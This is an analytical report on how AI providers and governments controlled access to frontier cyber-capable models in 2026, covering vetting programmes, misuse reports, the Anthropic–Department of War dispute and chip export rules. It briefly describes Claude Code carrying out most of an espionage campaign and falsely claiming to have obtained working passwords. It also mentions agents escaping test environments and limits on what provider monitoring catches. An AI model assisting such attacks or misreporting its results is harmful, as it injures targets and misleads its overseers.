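Anthropic feared that Claude Mythos Preview would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. It judged the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave it to selected organisations to use in finding and repairing flaws in important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April 2026 with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

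By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The company then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic would not name the new organisations. Publishing the names might have shown attackers where to try to steal access, but it would also have let outsiders see whether Anthropic was favouring its business partners.

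On 6 October, Anthropic (2026) announced a replacement, an expanded Cyber Verification Program that security professionals can apply to. All three of its tiers include Anthropic's most capable models. Glasswing's members are moving to the tier called Specialized Access. Entry now depends less on an invitation, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

Anthropic also introduced a rule to keep business customers' data for 30 days if they used Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so that it could review what they had done. Fable 5 was the version of Mythos with added safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public.

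### Daybreak: what the vetting unlocks

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained that models refused legitimate work. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

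| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No special application | Individuals and organisations | Businesses and other organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised hacking models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |
| Advanced requests completed, August 2026 | 1.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0%, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0%, with GPT-5.6-Cyber |

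Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused nearly all these requests because OpenAI had trained it to. The test shows that the serious risk begins with Red. It provides little evidence about Blue's value for everyday defence, such as checking a company's code or studying a virus, because OpenAI chose the kind of requests Red is meant for.

Much of Red's benefit comes from fewer refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained from Sol, does better than Sol on some tests of skill. But Sol did better on ExploitBench, which OpenAI also used to test Astra, under the standard limit on the number of steps. Somebody who got past Sol's refusals would therefore gain much of what Red's customers get through vetting.

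According to OpenAI's overview of the programme, an individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. The key makes it much harder for a thief to take over the account with a stolen password. OpenAI asks organisations about their security work and planned tasks, and considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, the extra abilities stay off until the customer enables them for particular staff or projects. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber can connect only from internet addresses approved in advance.

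Customers must agree in writing to test only systems that they own or have permission to test. They may not resell the access or build it into products for their own customers. OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that security companies in a separate partner programme may do both, so these partners help control their customers' access. OpenAI mentions monitoring but doesn't list what it records. Customers can lose access if they go beyond the approved scope or fail to keep up with the security rules. Existing individual users had until 1 October to get a hardware key.

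OpenAI cannot know from vetting what an approved company's employee will do next month, or what an agent will do during a task. It acknowledges that running models with fewer safeguards adds risk from misaligned models as well as from malicious people. It urges customers to keep agents in isolated environments and to have risky actions reviewed before they happen. Anthropic makes customers responsible for whatever their agents do, which gives customers a reason to be careful but does not stop an agent that has found a way out of its test environment.

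### What providers' misuse reports show

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made things up, for instance claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

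Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. A test before release could not have caught this campaign, but Anthropic's monitoring caught it only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Closing the accounts did not prevent the group from moving to another model. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others check its claims or look for the same intruders.

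In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's capabilities through distillation campaigns. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could generate in a few weeks, so a provider that checked accounts one at a time might notice nothing unusual. Anthropic did not sell to China, and the campaigns as it described them broke its rules on location, false accounts and training. The count comes from Anthropic alone and does not measure how much the copying improved the three companies' models.

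These reports contain only the misuse that a provider detected and chose to publish. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. The total would be about 50 if its monitors catch four networks in five, or about 400 if they catch one in ten. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Providers could narrow the range by having testers secretly misuse some accounts and publishing the share that the monitors caught. The figures would still leave out misuse of downloaded models, which no provider monitors.

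### Customers the contract cannot hold

A contract binds only its parties, so a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack cannot enforce OpenAI's usage policy against the attacker, and a criminal using stolen credentials never agreed to the policy. For customers who did agree to it, the usual penalty for a violation is losing access to a service that competitors also sell.

Closing an account may not keep the person out either. Anthropic forbids banned users to return under a new account and forbids others to give them access, which shows that it expects both. Resellers make evasion easier, because the provider may see one large customer where there are thousands of people. OpenAI's November policy requires the company's approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for an ordinary application that uses a model only for its own features.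 Legitimate resale also spreads the work of enforcement. For example, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) that it sells both Daybreak tiers through Amazon's cloud.

Monitoring conflicts with privacy because many businesses put confidential material into their requests and want the provider to keep none of it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their requests or the answers once it has processed them. Safety systems compatible with that promise used to check each exchange separately, so they could miss attacks that are visible only across several exchanges, each of which would look like ordinary research.

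OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns of misuse across related exchanges and sends the company a narrowly defined warning without revealing the content, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Projects with zero retention must now have this system in place to use GPT-6 Cyber. The one standing exception to zero retention is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child abuse, so that staff can review and report them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

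Anthropic relaxed its 30-day retention rule around the same time. It planned to let businesses keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud companies, and in the meantime it let eligible customers use Fable 5 with no retention.

Stored records are probably better than automatic warnings alone for catching misuse. An investigator who discovers a new attack method can search last month's records for it, whereas an automatic warning covers only what its designers thought to look for. But the records would also be valuable to a thief, and a bank that is not allowed to share its data might choose a provider that asks for less data. Anthropic's temporary exemption suggests it was under this pressure, because it gave up the records before their replacement was ready.

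The wider problem is that the provider earns money from the people it is supposed to police. Closing a fraudster's $20 account costs almost nothing, but cutting off a large company over a few suspicious employees could cost millions. Filters that stop criminals also annoy paying customers. Anthropic's ownership rule is evidence that a provider will sometimes give up a lot of revenue. It is weaker evidence that a provider will enforce its policies against paying customers, because the rule also kept Claude away from companies that might have copied it.

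### Cursor, and terms that also hurt a rival

A company can also profit from refusing to supply a competitor. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular programming tool, and proposed 12 November as the final day. SpaceX had just completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker, according to the Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February. One aim of the purchase was to compete with other companies' programming agents, including OpenAI's Codex (Fortune, 2026).

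OpenAI explained its decision in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It also said that the approaching release of Astra gave it a new level of responsibility for how customers used its models. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner.

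By contrast, the market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. IDC also noted that developers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts.

Some details support OpenAI. It withheld future models, including Astra, but left older models available for up to 11 weeks, which makes sense if Astra was the main worry. A developer with a separate account is also OpenAI's direct customer, so OpenAI can monitor and ban that person without relying on SpaceX. A supplier also has reason to be wary of a buyer whose owner has admitted to a breach.

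Still, OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any term in nearly four years as a customer. It made a prediction about the new owner, SpaceX, a direct competitor, and offered SpaceX no way to earn back its trust, such as an outside audit. The safety reason may well have been sincere, but a company with only commercial motives would probably have made the same decision.

One way to judge such a term is to ask whether it restricts dangerous models or competing ones. OpenAI's rule on distillation does poorly on this test. If the worry is that abilities spread without safeguards, the rule should depend on whether the new model will have safeguards. As written, it bars a careful competitor from training a substitute for OpenAI's models, but it may let a careless company train a specialised model that no one would buy in their place, as long as the company breaks no other rule. Anthropic's version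 covers every kind of model unless Anthropic gives permission, so it fits the stated danger more closely, though it also lets Anthropic decide which developers get permission.

### Licences for models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can also attach conditions, but it can't inspect requests or close accounts when others run the model themselves. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids dangerous and illegal uses of a set of medical models that Google has released, and of any model made by modifying them. If a hospital broke these terms on its own computers, Google would probably find out only if someone told it.

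Meta's licences for its Llama models banned uses such as weapons development and required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta could enforce the second condition much more easily than the first, because a company of that size is well known and has lawyers who read licences. Someone developing a weapon in private has little reason to fear a lawsuit, because Meta would not know about the violation.

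Many developers do not try to limit how their models are used. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both written for ordinary software, let people use, change and sell what they download on a few conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025 and expressly allowed others to distil it. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses such a model for an attack, but no provider can notice the attack being prepared.

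## When the customer is a government

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, is the best test so far of whether a seller's terms can bind a state. The department ran Claude on its own closed systems, which left Anthropic in much the same position as a company that has published a model's weights and cannot see how people use them.

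### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department accepted these bans for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

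That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop these two bans.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

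Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The supporting paperwork came afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

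### What the designation does, and to whom

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive purchases in case someone uses its products to spy on or sabotage government systems. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received one before Anthropic. Hegseth relied on two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute separately, because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under the second, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026) explains. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

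| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the department may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Exclude the supplier from department contracts and subcontracts |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
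| Effect in late November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

Neither statute supports Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, and the government conceded in court that he had no legal basis for it. The ban still hurt Anthropic's business. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

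The surviving designation is much narrower than the ban. An aircraft manufacturer might have to remove Claude from its work on a fighter jet but could keep using it to design airliners. Even on the fighter, the manufacturer does not have to act until a contracting officer gives it a specific written instruction, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The department has already asked contractors to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. A large contractor may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove which teams use it, so the designation probably affects more work than it legally covers.

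### Two courts, one set of facts

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic fair notice and a chance to respond. She did not think section 3252 applied, because Congress had written it to stop covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The department had also broken its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came from Michael, who held a different post.

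The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

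The D.C. Circuit's September ruling depended on the words "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse a military one. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act also required malicious intent.

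The courts drew opposite conclusions from some of the same evidence. Steptoe says the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's objection to a potential military operation. Lin's order describes what appear to be the same two incidents. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned how the military was using Claude in an operation, but Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. These seem weak grounds for excluding a supplier, though the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security.

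The majority's reasoning could apply to any frontier developer, since all the leading American ones train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could use the 2018 Act against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions interfere with its operations.

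On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep removing Claude, and Lin's injunction stops agencies from carrying out the president's wider order.

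### "Any lawful use" as a standard term

The demand also applied to other AI companies. On 9 January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. The order does not cover civilian agencies, but it makes the provision the default for any developer that wants to sell to the military. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors that had never raised its concerns.

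OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff published by the news site *The Information*, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

Whether he was right depends on who controls such a layer. If a developer runs the filters and sees what they catch, it has more influence over a military customer than Anthropic had, even if the contract permits every lawful use. If the department can turn the filters off, the layer is of little use. Anthropic had stricter wording but no way to enforce it. The government version of Claude included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

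Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Clearinghouse's list of filings.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's argument is about democracy. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance into statute, and courts interpret them, but nobody elected Amodei. If his company can forbid a lawful operation, another supplier with different politics could forbid one that most Americans support, such as helping an ally under attack. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

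Michael's account of the negotiations supports this. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either ban. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible, but a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. A right to grant exceptions also looks more like a veto than a fixed rule does.

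Anthropic accepts that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. It defends the two bans on different grounds. It says that Claude is not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, a claim about its own product that it is well placed to judge. The department could still disagree after its own tests and decide to take the risk, as it does with other equipment.

Anthropic objects to mass surveillance on the grounds that the law has not caught up with the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing from data brokers, often without a warrant. These purchases mattered less when analysts had time to study only a few people. A model could combine the same records into profiles of millions, and every step might be legal.

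"Lawful" may also be a weak limit on weapons. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Because it is department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use is therefore partly agreeing to rules that the customer can change later.

There is a good argument that Congress should fix bad laws rather than leave the job to a clause in one company's contract. The clause protects Americans only from surveillance with Claude, and the company can drop it whenever it likes. But it doesn't follow that Anthropic has to sell in the meantime.

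The two sides are closer on this than their public statements suggest. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet its needs. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its suppliers. The two sides still dispute whether the government may do more than switch suppliers. There is a reasonable case for keeping Claude out of subcontractors' work on military systems, since a refusal could cause the same trouble there. It is much harder to defend cutting a company off from unrelated customers because it would not agree to a clause.

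### A breach the vendor would never see

Even if Anthropic had won the argument over the contract, it would probably never have found out if the department then used Claude to search Americans' messages in bulk, because it cannot see the department's requests. Most of the people who knew would hold security clearances and could face prosecution for telling the company.

If Anthropic did find out, it could not switch the model off. According to Lin's order, the company cannot access, alter or disable a model once it has delivered it to the department's systems. Suing would also be difficult, because Anthropic has supplied the department through partners' platforms, and a subcontractor generally cannot sue the government directly. A direct contractor can usually win money but not an order requiring the government to stop. Secrecy might also end the case before the company won anything. In *General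 Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that if state secrets prevent a court from deciding such a claim, it should normally leave both sides where they were.

Anthropic's strongest response would be to withhold its next model. It cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so each improvement requires a new model, which the department has to obtain from the company. Without access to new models, the military would be left with one that fell further behind every few months. The strength of this threat depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors, though, and the department says it has plenty of other suppliers.

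A developer has almost no power to enforce contractual limits on a government customer. Limits trained into the model work better, because the model refuses no matter who is running it. But the D.C. Circuit's majority treated Claude's trained restrictions as evidence that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Under that ruling, training effective limits into a model gives the government a reason to exclude its developer.

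### What a state loses when a supplier leaves

The worst case for a military is losing a system during an operation. In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during one. In his next declaration, a week later, he left this out and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government later told the court that real-time access to deployed models was not its "true concern". The risk of a shutdown during an operation would be greater if the model ran on the developer's own servers, where the developer can close any account, including a government's.

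The worry about new versions has more substance. The department and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before it is used, partly with requests that imitate real tasks. Lin saw no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The tests may still miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances, for the same reason that the AI Security Institute's tests cannot fully predict what a model will do elsewhere. Excluding one developer does little to reduce this risk, because its competitors' models could fail in the same way.

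A state also loses time and quality when it changes supplier. Hegseth gave his department six months to replace Claude and insisted that Anthropic keep supplying it until then, although he had just called the company a threat to national security. Governments can limit this loss by keeping a second supplier ready and by writing contracts that let them keep using a delivered model for a fixed period after the supplier withdraws. Such a clause would address much of the department's concern about continuity without requiring a company to supply new models for uses it considers unsafe.

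The government does seem to have wanted Anthropic's products. In April 2026, while the Department of War was removing Claude from its systems, news reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun using Claude Mythos Preview.

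## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

The US government, which refused as a customer to let Anthropic limit how it used Claude, also regulates who abroad may obtain American AI chips. A seller who deliberately breaks these export rules can go to prison.

### How a licence requirement works

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS gives each type of controlled item an export control classification number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090.

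BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 consists of 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in D:5 and some other groups, about 45 countries in total, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Since November 2023, they have also needed one to send these chips to any subsidiary of a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the subsidiary operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A chip sold to a Beijing company's Tokyo office therefore needs a licence, even though Japan is not one of the 45 or so countries and sales to Japanese firms there normally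 do not need one.

When an exporter applies for a license, BIS may presume it will refuse, presume it will approve, or presume neither, which it calls case-by-case review. Exporters care about this starting point because there is usually little point in applying under a presumption of denial.

The controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. Sending it on to another country is a re-export, passing it to someone else in the same country is an in-country transfer, and either may require its own licence. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's best chips, but BIS claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. It keeps that authority when a foreign company builds the chip into a server, as the National Law Review (2026) explains.

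BIS decides which chips are advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), a measure that dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working with, in bits. Chips are faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths roughly comparable. BIS uses the highest result.

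Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many developers still use, does about 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (2 × 495 × 16). The strictest part of 3A090 covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some weaker chips with high performance for their size.

### From the first controls to the H200

The controls of October 2022 partly depended on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which had slower connections than the H100 but the same total processing performance (TPP). A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap by basing the controls on TPP instead. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and on additional chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export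 controls on advanced computing* (2024).

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have controlled model weights and required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the National Law Review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that this announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

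Policy on sales to China changed repeatedly. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fall just below the limits, with a TPP of about 2,400. On 9 April 2025, BIS told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. It did so in an is-informed letter, a private letter that imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion. In July the government reversed this decision, again without publishing anything, and sales resumed.

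The next change went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau says Nvidia's H200 meets both limits. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it is more than six times as powerful on this measure as the H20, which the government had blocked nine months earlier.

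Exporters must certify that they meet nine conditions. One caps sales to China in proportion to American shipments. Another requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

While BIS was changing its policy on chip sales, Chinese companies were renting computing power in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Operators there built data centres to sell computing power to Chinese customers, who could apparently rent chips they were not allowed to buy. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports in a letter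 telling the commerce secretary that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way.

BIS did not give notice or invite comment before issuing the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule's main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. A company is from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

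Under section 744.24, suppliers must also consider indirect customers. If a Singapore firm rents chips to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, BIS counts that as computing power provided for the Shenzhen company. It also adds up the chips at data centres that are connected to share resources and workloads as a single whole.

Suppliers must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use. This gives suppliers a strong incentive to ask, because they could otherwise avoid the rule by staying ignorant. Suppliers must also tell the data centre that it will need permission if it later switches to a restricted use.

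Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 points out that the rule leaves open what happens to a data centre that has applied but received no answer by then.

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. This could help companies like ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on recommendations. But the same chips can also train language models, so the exemption relies on data centres being able to tell the two uses apart. Katten also found that although the rule itself exempts these systems, its introduction suggests that existing services will need a licence after 90 days.

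Separately, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The rule is looser for the United Arab Emirates, with a presumption of approval for most exports and no licence requirement for some approved companies. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

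Suppose a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary wants to rent H100s from a data centre that has no other customers from restricted countries.

| Data centre | Chips rented to the subsidiary | TPP | Does the supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 5,000 H100s | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
| Japan, 5,000 H100s | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes, because the total exceeds 12 million |
| Japan, 1,000 H100s | 600 | 9.5 million | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, because the subsidiary uses more than half |
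| Malaysia, 5,000 H100s, locally owned | None | 0 | Yes, because the chips are going to Malaysia |

Two Chinese customers renting 400 chips each would probably also put a data centre over the limit. WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting the combined access of all restricted companies, though Katten advises data centres to track each customer group separately.

BIS will review licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. BIS has not said what would count for or against an application. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on decisions that outsiders may never see.

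### How much 12 million TPP can do

About 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, would reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 would be enough.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and compares it with an exception in the Diffusion Rule for small orders. That exception allowed 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). However, it limited only the chips shipped in a year, so a customer could have accumulated far more by using it every year. The new threshold applies to the total that restricted companies can use.

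At full speed on 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s do about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so 40% of that speed, or 3 × 10¹⁷, is a reasonable assumption. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, would take a little over two years. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's SB 53 applies, would take more than ten years. Using 8-bit numbers could halve these times, but no company hoping to compete at the frontier would still wait that long for one model.

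The threshold is less of an obstacle to smaller models. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was among the best open-weight models of its time. DeepSeek reported that the model's main training took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s. With 760 H800s, the same work would take about five months, not counting earlier experiments, which may need more computing power than the final run.

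A company could also rent just under the limit at ten separate data centres, for a total of about 7,600 H100s. If all of them could work on one model without losing speed, the run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take 77 days instead of two years. In ordinary training, though, the chips exchange updates constantly, and sites connected closely enough for that would probably count as linked.

Researchers have developed training methods in which distant sites exchange updates much less often. A customer could use them to combine data centres whose owners know nothing about each other, and a supplier probably could not then be said to know that the sites were linked. It is even easier to split up work that does not need to happen in one place, such as testing ideas, generating training data or answering users' questions. The rule probably does more to prevent one huge training run than to limit the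 total computing power Chinese companies use.

### Whether renting out a chip is an export

According to WilmerHale, BIS earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. For example, an engineer in Beijing who rents a chip in Malaysia does not receive the chip itself.

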